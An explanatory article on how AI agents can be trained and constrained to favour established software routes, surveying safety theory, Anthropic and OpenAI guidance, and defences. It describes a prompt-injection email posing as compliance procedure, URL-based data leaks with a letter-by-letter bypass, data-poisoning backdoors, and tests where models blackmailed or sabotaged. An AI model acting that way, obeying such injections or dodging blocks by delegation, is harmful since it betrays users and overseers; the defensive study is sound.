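*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far a wrong reward can move the agent but doesn't correct the reward. The paper also notes that some recent large-scale language model training omits the penalty.

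A weak penalty may also fail to preserve good alternatives. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that a penalty weak enough to let the agent approach the best possible reward can also let the probability of the best responses collapse. The penalty strongly counteracts this collapse only after that probability has shrunk exponentially. An agent that has learned to use one add-on almost exclusively may therefore have few alternatives left when somebody hijacks that add-on.

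### Why more training data barely helps

A base policy is usually an imitator, a model that has learned to predict what trusted people would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent kept close to an imitator can still behave very differently from the people being imitated.

Suppose staff never disable a certain security check. A finite record of their actions can't prove that they never would, so an imitator trained on it might give disabling the check a probability of 0.1%. An agent that disables it 0.1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the staff.

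The main theorem is about what happens the first time the agent meets something new. It assumes an ideal imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of the staff's behaviour. The imitator gives an n-bit program a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. The argument has four steps.

1. Take any program that has predicted the staff well so far. Write a variant that behaves identically until some event E happens for the first time, and from then on pursues the highest reward.
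2. The variant needs only Δ extra bits, mainly to describe E, the reward and a way of searching for good actions. Δ is small if these are simple.
3. Until E happens, the original and the variant make the same predictions. No amount of data can favour one over the other, so the variant keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least that much probability to the switch. An agent that makes the switch pays at most Δ bits of divergence, or about 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of its life.

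If Δ were 20, the total divergence would be at most 14 nats, whether the agent went on to take a hundred actions or a million. The penalty per action would look tiny, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total divergence.

More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, since an event that has already happened no longer counts as new. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

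Suppose an agent has learned from records of ten million installations and then meets its first outage of the package registry. A short rule such as "when the registry is down, turn off the age check" may not match how the staff would behave, but the records can't rule it out because they contain no outages.

Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model to see whether anything similar happens in practice. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open model from 2023, played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent earned more reward when a third model rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers gave the agent a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation instead of a penalty, because in their attempts a penalty either had little effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy or stopped it from learning at all.

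With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more of these empty exchanges into the conversation. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after them the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction, with less success.

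Ten nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

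The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the researchers say they did not confirm the theorem's prediction that agents will find behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward. Mixtral is also far weaker than current models. The result does show that an agent can accept a small penalty at the start to move the base model into an unusual pattern, and then follow that pattern with almost no further penalty. An agent that improvises once in a long task could do the same.

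Changing the measure of distance does not easily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, another common measure, does worse. Under that constraint, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the base policy perfectly imitates the trusted people.

They propose changing the imitator instead, so that it keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 100%, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. The invented example below uses three models of an engineer's choices.

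| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the popular add-on | 70% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Use the calendar company's own tool | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Write new code | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

If one of the models is correct, the cautious imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the real engineer would. A divergence limit measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the engineer. The agent would ask less often as it learned. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently for a large language model. It also assigns the popular add-on a probability of 50% whether or not someone hijacked the add-on last night.

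### Planning for the worst plausible world

A pessimistic agent changes how it predicts the results of its actions, whereas the methods so far restrict the actions themselves. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a list of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the world responds to its actions. The agent takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%, then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

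Suppose the calendar agent has three world-models, with these invented beliefs and values.

| World-model | Belief | Value of a new add-on | Value of the established one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work well | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The new one has minor faults | 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The new one steals data | 10% | 0 | 0.7 |

An agent that maximises average value picks the new add-on, which is worth 0.78 on average. An 85% pessimist does the same, because the first two models cover 90% of its belief. A 95% pessimist must also consider the third model, in which the new add-on is worth nothing, so it picks the established one without needing an explicit rule to do so.

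Pessimism would stop the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, a trusted person or system that can choose the next action. At each step, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor, as follows.

1. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to how much it believes each.
2. It calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
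3. It defers if the mentor's result beats its own worst-case value by more than a randomly drawn positive margin.
4. It also defers if its own worst-case value is zero, which means that no plan is safe in every world it is considering.

The theorem guarantees that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. It gives no rate for either, so a firm can't use it to work out how long it would need to keep a mentor available.

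According to the safety theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, so such an event will happen only if the mentor causes it first. The developer doesn't have to list the events to avoid.

The proof imagines a shadow of the true world that is identical to it until some event E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can separate the shadow from the truth. The agent therefore never dismisses the shadow if it is pessimistic enough, and in the shadow world causing E is worthless. The probability that the guarantee holds is at least

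1 − (1 − b) / (c · w),

where b is the level of pessimism, w is the agent's initial belief in the true world, and c is its belief in the shadow relative to the truth. If c and w were both one in a thousand, limiting the chance of failure to 1% would take b = 99.999999%. Letting the mentor act for a while first would help, because the agent would then begin with more belief in the true world.

The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that a program can recognise E within certain limits on time and memory. Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an ideal because it is practical to compute only with very simple sets of world-models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a much rougher version of pessimism to language models, penalising responses about which the system is uncertain when scoring them for best-of-N selection.

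*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts on its own when its situation is close to one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. The paper measures success by multiplying the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because small risks add up over a long life. A 99.9% chance at each of 1,000 steps leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The paper proves that the agent can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor.

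*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. This works if the agent meets enough familiar situations. Plaut proves that the agent has no safe way to learn if everything it meets is far from anything familiar. The guarantee also weakens exponentially as the number of features describing a situation grows, so it is most meaningful when a few numbers are enough to describe each situation.

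Any of these agents can misjudge a favourite that has been hijacked. In the table above, suppose the calendar agent moves 2% of its belief from the first model to a fourth, in which somebody hijacked the established add-on this morning. A 95% pessimist still ignores that possibility, but a 99% pessimist includes it, finds that either add-on could be worth nothing, and defers. The 99% pessimist would also defer on ordinary mornings until experience had made a hijack seem less likely, so an attacker only has to wait until then to hijack the add-on.

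### Golden Handcuffs

Golden Handcuffs, a design from April 2026, makes an agent cautious by having it treat rewards as low as −L as possible, where L is large, even though real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, might receive −L forever if it does.

The agent considers every computable world and gives simpler worlds more weight. It then works like this.

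1. It updates its beliefs from everything it has seen.
2. It calculates the highest value it can expect from here on, including the chance of −L.
3. If that value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action.
4. Otherwise the agent usually takes the action with the highest expected value. Occasionally it gives a mentor control for a while in order to learn.

The agent plans as if step 3 did not exist, so it gains nothing by trying to avoid the handover.

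If the agent thinks there is a probability p that it will get −L from now on, its expected value is at most (1 − p) − L · p. This bound falls to the threshold of −1 when p is 2/(L + 1). With L at 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's agent considers only the worst of its chosen worlds, whereas this agent weighs every possibility by its probability and gives bad outcomes extremely low values.

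The performance guarantee is more specific than Cohen and Hutter's. Regret is the total reward the agent misses by not following its best mentor from the start. Over T steps, it grows roughly as T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor and any constants, the agent misses about 10,000 units of reward over a million steps, or 0.01 per step, and a million units over a billion steps, or 0.001 per step. The time the agent spends learning from mentors grows at about the same rate, so it becomes a smaller share of the total time.

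Step 3 adds a number of safety handovers that doesn't grow with T. On average, there are at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1 / w)

of them, where γ is how much the agent values each step relative to the one before and w is its initial belief in the true world. That limit can still be enormous. With L at 1,000, γ at 0.99 and w at one in a million, it is about 1.4 million steps. The true number may be much smaller.

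The safety guarantee covers any event E that a program can recognise, in a finite but possibly very long time. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest such program and C is a fixed constant, then whenever

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent never causes E until a mentor has caused it first. Events with short descriptions get the most protection, and these include the simple switches that undermine a KL penalty. But each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the guarantee needs, and so doubles the limit on safety handovers. An L large enough for fairly complicated disasters may produce an agent that constantly needs a mentor.

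With a larger L, the agent also needs more than one precedent. If L is 100 times the minimum for some event, mentors must cause that event about nine times before the agent can.

The design has several acknowledged limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly, and a version restricted to events that a program can recognise quickly would still be very slow. The agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so it would refuse a harmless improvement that no mentor had tried, and it couldn't achieve anything beyond its mentors' abilities. The guarantee is useful only if the mentors never cause the disaster themselves, which may be hard to ensure when they take over partway through a situation the agent has created. The agent might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who stopped the original might be unable to stop the successor. Only experiments can show whether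 a practical version could be both useful and safe.

### A poisoned favourite doesn't look new

The guarantees for pessimistic agents and Golden Handcuffs depend on possibilities that experience hasn't ruled out. Before anyone has installed an add-on, the agent can't rule out that installing one leads to disaster. A hijacker relies on the agent being able to rule this out after a thousand harmless installations.

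The theorems define an event by what the agent has seen and what it does next. If a hijacked add-on looks the same as a clean one, the agent has the same history and takes the same action whichever one it installs, so any event that includes one installation also includes the other. Even if no agent has ever sent the firm's client list to a criminal, that novelty doesn't bring the disaster under the theorems.

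The two versions have different cryptographic fingerprints, so an agent that checks fingerprints can see that the contents have changed. But contents change with every update, so once the mentors have approved a few hundred updates, seeing a new fingerprint is familiar to the agent. A developer could require the agent to ask a mentor about each new fingerprint, but it would then have to ask about every update.

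Even then, the theorems guarantee only that the mentor acts first. The harmful TanStack releases had valid provenance, so a careful engineer who checked the provenance that evening would have found nothing wrong. An agent that deferred to that engineer would have followed the procedure and still installed the malware.

To protect an agent whose favoured option may be poisoned, we must also assume that the adversary can't control all the evidence about that option. Everitt and colleagues prove that without some such limit, no agent can do well. They pair each possible world with another in which good and bad are swapped, but corrupt signals make the two look identical. Whatever the agent does, it does badly in one of them. Knowing that some signals are corrupt isn't enough either. In one family of worlds with at most two corrupt states, an agent that tried to allow for the corruption still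 did almost as badly as possible.

They also prove that an agent can sometimes learn an option's true value despite corrupt reports. Suppose the agent sees reports on each option from several sources, at most k of which are corrupt. It can learn the true value if at least one source is known to be safe, or if it has more than 2k sources. In the second case a majority vote must be right, because at most k reports are wrong and all the others agree.

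For the calendar agent, the sources could be security scanners, the calendar company, and the firm's own test machine. If the firm assumes that an attacker can mislead at most two sources, it needs five. All five must examine the same version. The theorem also assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake, so the agent must have their reports before it installs anything.

Under the theorem, a source is corrupt if its report is wrong for any reason. An honest scanner that misses the malware counts against the limit as much as a bribed one. Five scanners that look for the same signs could all miss it, so the firm should choose sources that would fail for different reasons.

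An agent that learns only from old records needs a similar assumption about its data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study an adversary who can alter a fraction ε of the records. In the standard model they use, some loss is unavoidable and grows in proportion to ε times the number of features that describe a situation. They prove that no method can adapt to an unknown ε if the records also leave out some of what the agent needs to know. The agent must then be told ε in advance to choose the right amount of pessimism.

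An attacker can also poison the model that serves as the base policy, and may need only a small fraction of its training data to do so. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents compromised models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attacks planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. A KL penalty measured from such a model would treat the backdoor as normal behaviour and help preserve it.

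## Teaching the preference to a language-model agent and enforcing it

The companies that train language models can't build the ideal agents that the formal guarantees assume. Instead, they write down how they want a model to behave, train it on that description and on examples, and put controls around it. Developers already ask models for something close to a preference for established routes, though for different reasons.

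### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic trains its general-purpose models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a long description of the character and behaviour the company wants. The document asks the models to keep a "strong prior towards conventional, expected behavior", meaning a starting assumption that takes a lot of evidence to overturn.

Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a model that finds evidence, partway through a task, that the company it works for is running a huge fraud. They give four reasons why the model should hesitate to act on its own.

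- It often has little context. There may be an innocent explanation, or somebody may already be investigating.
- It can't always check a claim, take time to reflect or ask a colleague, and somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke it.
- Many copies of it are running, so one error can recur across many conversations and be hard to correct.
- A series of plausible steps can lead it to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on.

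They allow the model to act alone only when the evidence is overwhelming and the stakes are very high. Even then, they want it to choose the mildest option, such as raising a concern or declining to continue, preferably before the work begins. They point out that a surgeon with doubts should decline the operation rather than stop halfway through.

The passage concerns independent intervention, not choosing popular software or sellers, so a model could follow it perfectly and still install the wrong calendar add-on. Its reasons also apply only partly to choosing routes. An agent comparing add-ons lacks context, and a persuasive listing can lead it to a bad choice through a series of plausible steps, which favours a tested default. But the agent can't easily check a download count either, and if every copy of the agent trusts the same popular add-on, someone who hijacks that add-on can reach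 them all.

Another line in the document bears more directly on the choice of route. Askell and Carlsmith want the model to accept a somewhat worse average result in return for less variation, especially in unfamiliar situations. This supports trying a new skill in a test account first, but not installing a favourite without inspecting it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version says models should follow relevant social and professional norms and has more guidance on side effects, the changes an agent causes beyond the result it was asked for. The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier already described controlling side effects as a way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes.

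OpenAI also wants its agents to use initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling what they change in the real world. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment where instructions don't cover the situation, within the limits of human intent and oversight. An agent told to "connect the calendar to email" therefore has to choose the add-on itself, and under the guidance on side effects it should avoid unwanted changes, whichever add-on is more popular.

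Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found several changes that affect an agent's choice of route. Under the new text, a model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or doing it indirectly. It should also treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or is described as one. This second rule addresses the mistake in Anthropic's hacking tests, where models believed that real companies were part of an exercise.

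The third change moves control of side effects from a root-level principle to a user-level one, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regretted this, though it may make little practical difference, since users could already authorise a great deal. But a firm that wants a limit to hold even when an employee types "install whatever you need" has to enforce it outside the model.

### Demonstrations and reasons

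The simplest way to teach a route preference is to train the model to imitate examples of agents choosing established routes. The examples teach the model what to do in similar situations, but it may learn the wrong rule from them.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 demonstrations, and the most downloaded add-on is the right choice in 980 of them. A model that has learned "popular means safe" matches 98% of the examples. It may do well until somebody buys downloads to make a malicious add-on look popular.

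Training a model on a narrow behavior can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person. The model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A model trained to always take the popular option might likewise start following the majority on other matters. This is speculation, but it is a reason to explain the preference to the model instead of drilling it.

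*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared examples with and without reasons. It studied what it calls agentic misalignment, rather than software. In fictional scenarios, a model with a strong goal could advance it by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time.

The researchers first generated scenarios similar to the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI behaved well. They then added an instruction to the prompt to generate better transcripts, and removed it before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation as well as avoiding the harmful option. The best instruction asked the AI to be open about uncertainty, respect established rules and norms, and leave final decisions to humans. This resembles the preference for established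 routes.

For the last dataset in the table, they dropped the test-like scenarios. A user faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave advice. (Tokens are the pieces of words that models read and write.)

| Added training | Amount | Harmful behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
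| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on data similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so scores on that test alone would have made a narrow fix look like a general one. The advice dataset gave the best overall result in the audits, with a fraction of the training text.

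The quality of the explanations mattered. To produce the advice dataset, a model drafted each answer, reviewed it against the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful behaviour went back up to 19%.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well and the narration gives their reasons. A large set of this material, which didn't need to mention blackmail, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reward training.

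These results support teaching an agent why a route earns trust, for instance that a good record belongs to a particular version. But spotting a hijacked package, unlike declining to blackmail an engineer, takes facts and checks as well as values. A model that can explain why fingerprints matter can still fail to compare them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods don't replace well-designed rewards, and they don't claim the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed one.

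### Rewarding the route as well as the result

Suppose a new add-on delivers the client's message 98% of the time and steals data 5% of the time, while the established one delivers 90% of the time and steals data 0.1% of the time. If the developer gives the agent a reward of 1 for each delivery and no penalty for theft, the agent averages 0.98 with the new add-on and 0.90 with the established one, so training pushes it towards the more dangerous add-on.

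A bonus above 0.08 for using the more popular add-on reverses the ranking. However, it also rewards the agent for installing that add-on on the night of a hijack, because the message still arrives and the add-on is still popular.

In a training environment, the developer knows which add-ons are malicious, having planted the malware. The reward can therefore depend on the harm itself:

reward = 1 if the message arrives − H if the add-on steals data.

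The reward is then 0.98 − 0.05H for the new add-on and 0.90 − 0.001H for the established one, so the established one is better whenever H is above about 1.6. A hijack lowers the agent's reward, so the agent has a reason to look for signs of one.

A developer could also reward the checks an agent makes before installing a package. But the agent might learn to run a fingerprint check for the reward and then install the package whatever the result. To prevent this, the developer can train it on pairs of environments that differ only in whether the fingerprint matches the record. If the agent gets credit only for acting correctly in both, it can't earn the reward by running the check and ignoring the result.

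If another model scores the routes, the agent picks up that model's mistakes. Kutasov and colleagues tried choosing training examples with the reward model they normally used to judge answers, and this worked even less well than selecting examples where the AI avoided the harmful option. They suspect the reward model was poor at judging behavior in such scenarios. A reward model that took a high download count as proof of quality would train the agent to make the same error.

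### Practising against persuasive adversaries

An agent in a practice environment has to avoid a trap itself, against an adversary that can adapt, whereas a demonstration shows it how somebody else avoided one.

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated a simplified New York in which 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach assigned destinations. Another 100 "Red" agents earned advertising revenue by persuading Blue agents to pass billboards. The agents didn't know which side the others were on, so they had to work out whose directions to trust. All the agents began as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

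After each of ten rounds, the researchers labelled examples from the journeys as desirable or undesirable and trained the agents on both sides to produce more of the desirable ones. Blue agents reached their destinations 46.0% of the time before training and 57.3% after the tenth round. The share that passed a billboard was lowest in the eighth round, at 70.7%, so the safest agents and the most successful ones came from different rounds.

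Training also made Blue agents better at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply suspicious of everyone. They rejected good advice from one another less often, while still refusing more than 90% of direct suggestions to go to a billboard.

Agents refused nine suggestions in ten but still mostly ended up at billboards. Repetition might explain part of this, since an agent that gives in one time in ten has a 72% chance of giving in at least once in twelve attempts. Sinha and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to delayed or indirect influence, where an agent refuses the suggestion but reaches a billboard later. However, they counted every visit to a billboard, so their count may include agents that got lost.

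Scoring the calendar agent only at the moment of installation would miss later mistakes. The agent might refuse a suspicious add-on, then accept a "compatibility helper" from the same publisher three steps later. The training environment should therefore run until the client has the message and check where the data went.

The study also gives reason for caution about using models as judges. Three models rated samples of the journeys and agreed fairly well on whether an agent was heading for its destination (0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but poorly on how easily it was manipulated (0.20). A test with planted malware is easier to score because the developer knows whether the agent ran it.

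Practice can also teach an agent the wrong attack rate. Suppose a warning appears for 90% of hijacked releases and 1% of clean ones. If half the releases in training are hijacked, a warning means a 99% chance of a hijack. For an add-on with a 0.046% risk per use, like the busy route in the earlier comparison, the same warning means only about a 4% chance. An agent trained on the first mix would treat nearly every false alarm as an attack.

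A trap without any visible clue is worse still, because the agent can't learn to recognise it and can only learn to avoid popular add-ons in general. Attacks like that are better left to controls outside the model.

### Controls outside the model

Flattery and persuasion have no effect on a program that checks a package's name and fingerprint against a list. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to rules, but they accept that firm rules make sense when mistakes would have severe consequences or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. Installing software and paying suppliers often meet both conditions.

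A real attack shows why a learned preference for established routes isn't enough on its own. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reproduces a malicious email from 2025 that outside researchers used against ChatGPT. The email was a prompt injection, which means it hid instructions for a model in material the model would read. It listed ordinary office tasks, then told the assistant that it had full authorisation to fetch employee profiles from approved sources and should submit the details to a "compliance validation system". An agent that had learned to follow standard company procedure might well obey, because the attacker wrote the request to look like that procedure.

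A list of approved destinations would stop the submission no matter how official the email sounded, as long as the agent could not edit the list. For packages, each entry should include the publisher, version and fingerprint, because a list of names alone would have let the hijacked release of keyv through. For sellers, each entry should include the bank account and a spending limit, so that a forged invoice or a seller who suddenly turns dishonest cannot cost the firm more than it has decided to risk.

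OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted websites did not seem enough to protect the company's agents. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other sites, so a link that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings without thinking.

The attack OpenAI had in mind uses the URL itself to leak data. A malicious page gets an agent to open a URL on the attacker's site that ends with, say, the user's email address, which the attacker then reads in the site's logs. The agent may open the URL in the background, to load an image, so the user sees nothing.

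OpenAI's defence is to let its agents automatically open only addresses already known to be public. It works as follows.

1. A separate program explores the public web and records the exact addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to open an address automatically, the system looks for an exact match in that record.
3. If there is a match, the agent opens the address.
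4. If there isn't, the system tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning and leaves the decision to them.

An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything private from it. The rule resembles the route preference in relying on earlier use, but it is narrower. It requires an independent record of the exact address rather than a good reputation for the whole site, so an attacker can't satisfy it by making a site popular.

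OpenAI says the rule protects only against leaks through the address. A known page can still contain lies or malicious instructions. A patient attacker might also get round the rule. If the record included 26 of the attacker's pages, one for each letter, an agent tricked into opening them in the right order could spell out a password. Other defences would have to detect the strange sequence.

The layers fail in different places, which is the main reason to combine them.

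| Danger | Trained preference | Approved list with fingerprints | Waiting period | Known-address rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor with a similar name | Often catches it | Catches it | Delays it | No help |
| Hijacked release of a favourite | Catches it if the agent checks a visible clue | Catches it until somebody approves that release | Usually catches it if others find it in time | No help |
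| Attacker's request posing as company procedure | May be fooled | Blocks unlisted packages and sellers | No help | Helps only if the data would travel in the address |
| Approved seller who turns dishonest | May notice unusual behaviour | Limits the loss | No help | No help |
| Faulty code the agent wrote itself | May avoid writing it | No help | No help | No help |

The last row matters because an agent blocked by a strict list may write its own code or ask another agent to install an add-on for it. OpenAI's rule against using delegation to get round restrictions addresses this, but OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the agent also has to practise stopping when it is blocked and telling somebody.

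### A recipe for the calendar agent

A developer could combine these methods as follows. The numbers are invented, and a real project would adjust them after testing.

The first step is to write a page or two about choosing add-ons, with a reason for each principle. The agent should start from the calendar company's own link, because people can buy downloads to make an add-on look popular. It should install a version others have already run, because the track record applies to that version. It should stop and report when it finds no good evidence for an add-on, because an unfinished job usually does less harm than a stolen client list.

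The second step is to write conversations in which the model gives advice based on those principles. An office manager might ask whether to switch to a three-week-old add-on with 20,000 downloads, and the model would explain what the download count does and doesn't prove. A human or model reviewer should then rewrite each answer to fit the principles, since skipping this step removed most of the benefit in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment. Some conversations should be about suppliers or office procedures, so that the model doesn't learn a rule that applies only to calendars.

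Next come demonstrations in which an agent uses real tools and briefly explains its choice, followed by practice in environments like these.

| Situation | Share of practice | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| The popular add-on is clean and its latest version is old enough | 50% | Install it |
| Its latest version is two hours old | 10% | Install the last version that is old enough |
| Its downloads are fake, and the calendar company links to a quieter add-on | 10% | Install the quieter one |
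| A hijacker has changed the contents of a version, so the fingerprint no longer matches | 8% | Stop and report it |
| It demands access to all client records, and a quieter, well-documented one needs only email addresses | 7% | Install the quieter one |
| It can't handle the number of clients, and a well-documented rival can | 5% | Install the rival |
| Attackers are exploiting a flaw in it, and an independent source confirms that today's release fixes the flaw | 5% | Install today's release |
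| No add-on has good evidence behind it | 5% | Report this and offer a trial in a test account |

An agent that always installed the latest version of the most popular add-on would be right in only 55% of these cases, so "popular means safe" is a poor rule here, even though the popular add-on is still the most common answer. Each situation should also have a nearly identical version in which one different fact changes the right action, and the names, prices and order of the options should vary.

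For the reward, the developer could give 1 point for a job done safely, 0.8 for stopping to ask a human, and −20 for installing something malicious. If the agent thinks there is a chance p that an add-on is malicious, installing earns

(1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p

on average. This is better than asking only when p is below about 1%. The agent would install the popular add-on on an ordinary day, when the risk is 0.046%, but ask after a warning that raises the risk to 4%. It would also ask before installing the skill with 20,000 downloads from the earlier ClawHub calculation, which had nearly a one-in-five chance of being malicious.

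These thresholds work only if the agent's estimates are roughly right, and the mix in the table contains far too many attacks to teach accurate estimates. A last round of practice should restore realistic odds, with about 24 false alarms for each real one if the warning is as reliable as the one described earlier. It doesn't have to include thousands of uneventful installations for every hijack. If a warning appeared for 10% of clean releases, it would mean only a 0.4% chance of a hijack, and the agent would do better to install.

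The developer should run some training sessions with the approved list and waiting period switched on. When either one blocks an add-on, the agent should earn credit for reporting the block and lose credit for writing a substitute or passing the job to another agent. The developer should switch both controls off in other sessions, because an agent that always trains behind a filter may learn that whatever gets through is safe, and then install a hijacked release as soon as somebody approves it by mistake.

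## Deciding when an agent may take a new route

An agent that stops whenever a route is unfamiliar avoids many traps, but it also never uses anything that other firms haven't used first. A new add-on needs about 3,000 clean uses before its record supports a failure rate below 0.1%, and those uses will never happen if every agent waits for the record. Agents also miss better methods and keep following old practices after the reasons for them are gone. For example, an agent might still split every mailing into batches of 50 even though the mail service dropped that limit years ago.

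Language models already overuse familiar tools. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues gave eight models, all now old, 525 Python tasks that named no library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. An unneeded library usually does little harm, but the models also chose Python in 58% of cases where they were starting a project that needed speed and Python was a poor fit. They never chose Rust, a language built for such work. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) suggests that this habit may reinforce itself, because models help more with languages that are common in their training data, which leads more people to use those languages.

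### How a crowd settles on the worse option

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explain how sensible people can all follow each other to a bad choice. An information cascade begins when someone's best option is to copy earlier choices, regardless of their own evidence.

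Suppose one of two calendar add-ons is better, with equal odds for each. Firms choose between them one after another. Each firm tests both for an afternoon, and the test identifies the better one 70% of the time. Each firm can also see what earlier firms chose, but not their test results.

1. The first firm follows its own test.
2. If the second firm's test agrees with the first firm's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is tied and it follows its own test.
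3. If the first two firms chose the same add-on, the third firm follows them even when its own test disagrees, because two tests outweigh one.
4. The fourth firm knows that the third would have made that choice whatever its test had found. It has learned nothing new, so it also follows the first two, and so does every later firm.
5. If the first two firms chose differently, their tests cancel out and the third firm is in the same position as the first.

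Both of the first two tests are right 49% of the time and wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise the process starts again. The chance that the crowd settles on the worse add-on is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%.

The figure depends on how firms break ties. If an undecided firm flips a coin, as in Bikhchandani and colleagues' version, the crowd settles on the worse add-on about 25% of the time. Either way, most of the available evidence goes unused. If 100 firms pooled their test results, the majority of results would favor the worse add-on less than one time in 50,000.

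An agent that sees 10,000 users may treat them as 10,000 endorsements, when the evidence behind them is two afternoons of testing. The later firms would have adopted the add-on whatever their tests had found, so their choices provide no evidence about its quality or safety.

The model leaves out what happens after a firm adopts the add-on. That evidence can still be informative, but only about faults that users would notice and report. An agent should therefore count the users who looked for harm.

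Banerjee gives an extreme case with two restaurants. People initially think A is very slightly more likely to be better. Of 100 people, 99 have private evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A chooses first. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, which leaves only the slight lean towards A, and all 100 end up there. If the second person had gone to B anyway, the other 98 would have followed.

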